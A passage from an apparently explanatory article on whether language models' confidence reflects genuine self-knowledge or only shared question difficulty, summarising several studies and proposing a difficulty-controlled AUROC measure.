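| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |

In six of the seven rows, the crowd predicted a model's errors better than the model did. This is good evidence that a model's forecast of its own ability mostly reflects what is hard for models in general. It is weaker evidence about the scores that most size studies use, because the models gave only a yes or no and, in these tests, judged a question before answering it. Confidence in a finished answer can draw on the attempt. The study also doesn't compare sizes within families.

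### Evidence that some self-knowledge exists

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no sign of self-knowledge either. It trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which questions each of them would get right. Neither model predicted its own results better than the other did, and the strength of the predictor mattered more than whether it was judging itself. The larger models in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues may therefore have been better judges simply because they knew more about the questions.

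Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests can hide self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its internal activity as it read a question, and compared them with probes that used another model's activity. On full test sets, the model's own activity usually gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that detects whether one model knows the answer will usually be right about the other too.

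On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's activity did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It gave no advantage on maths questions. Selecting questions this way probably exaggerates the advantage, because any private information in the other model's activity about its own correctness now leads to the wrong prediction. But if neither model's activity contained private information, there should be no consistent advantage to exaggerate. The main experiment used three models of 7B to 9B. A further test with a 32B model gave the same overall pattern, but that isn't enough to say whether the amount of private information grows with size.

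Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, examined whether models can predict how well they will do on different kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. They tested 27 open models with 2B to 31B parameters and six closed models of undisclosed size. Before a model answered any test questions, they showed it two examples of each kind of task and asked how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right.

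To remove shared difficulty, they fitted one line predicting the model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average accuracy, and another predicting the model's forecasts from that same average. What each line leaves unexplained is particular to the model. The correlation between the two leftovers is the score, and a forecast that only follows shared difficulty gets zero. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, three of the eleven kinds look like this:

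| Kind of task | Accuracy | Other models' average | Accuracy left over | Forecast | Forecast left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching large images | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Visual maths | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The model's forecasts correctly identified its relative strength in reading text and relative weakness in visual maths, but missed its strength in searching large images. Its score over all eleven kinds of task was 0.33. The open models averaged 0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so their forecasts gave little or no information about their own abilities.

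The probability that models assigned to their own answers did better, scoring 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34) when averaged over just five questions of each kind. Other models' probabilities on the same questions scored about zero, so the signal didn't come from the questions alone. When Kim and Moon asked models to state their confidence right after answering, the score was only 0.13. Token probabilities therefore seem to contain some self-knowledge that is missing from stated confidence. A study of model size that uses only stated confidence could miss this self-knowledge, or mistake a growing ability to report it for growing self-knowledge.

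### Does a warning have to be about the model itself?

For a user who wants to know whether an answer is wrong, it doesn't matter whether the warning reflects self-knowledge or general difficulty. If a larger model is better at recognising questions that are hard for everyone, its users get better warnings. Kim and Moon accept that knowing shared difficulty is already useful. When they compared two kinds of task, the other models' average accuracy identified the harder one for a given model 94% of the time, while the model's own forecasts did so 52% of the time.

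The objection is right about warnings, but those figures also suggest that the best warning may come from outside the model. A developer who has records of how other models performed might gain more from those records than from buying a larger model for its confidence scores. More accurate open models were no better than less accurate ones at picking which task was harder for them (the correlation with accuracy was 0.04).

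Shared difficulty is much less useful for choosing between models. If a program has to send a question to one of two equally accurate models, knowing that the question is hard for both doesn't help. The choice depends on which model is more likely to be right, and Moran and Whiting found almost no information about that in the models' yes or no judgments.

To show that self-knowledge grows with size, a study therefore needs to control for shared difficulty. One option is to group the questions by how many models in a separate panel answered them correctly, then calculate AUROC within each group and average the results. The panel should leave out the whole family under study, because models trained on similar text are likely to have similar gaps, and including them would remove some of the self-knowledge the study is meant to measure. In the example with easy and hard questions, this control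 lowers AUROC from 0.81 and 0.85 to 0.5 for both sizes. If the larger model still has a higher AUROC within the groups, its uncertainty estimates contain information about its answers that the panel's results don't.
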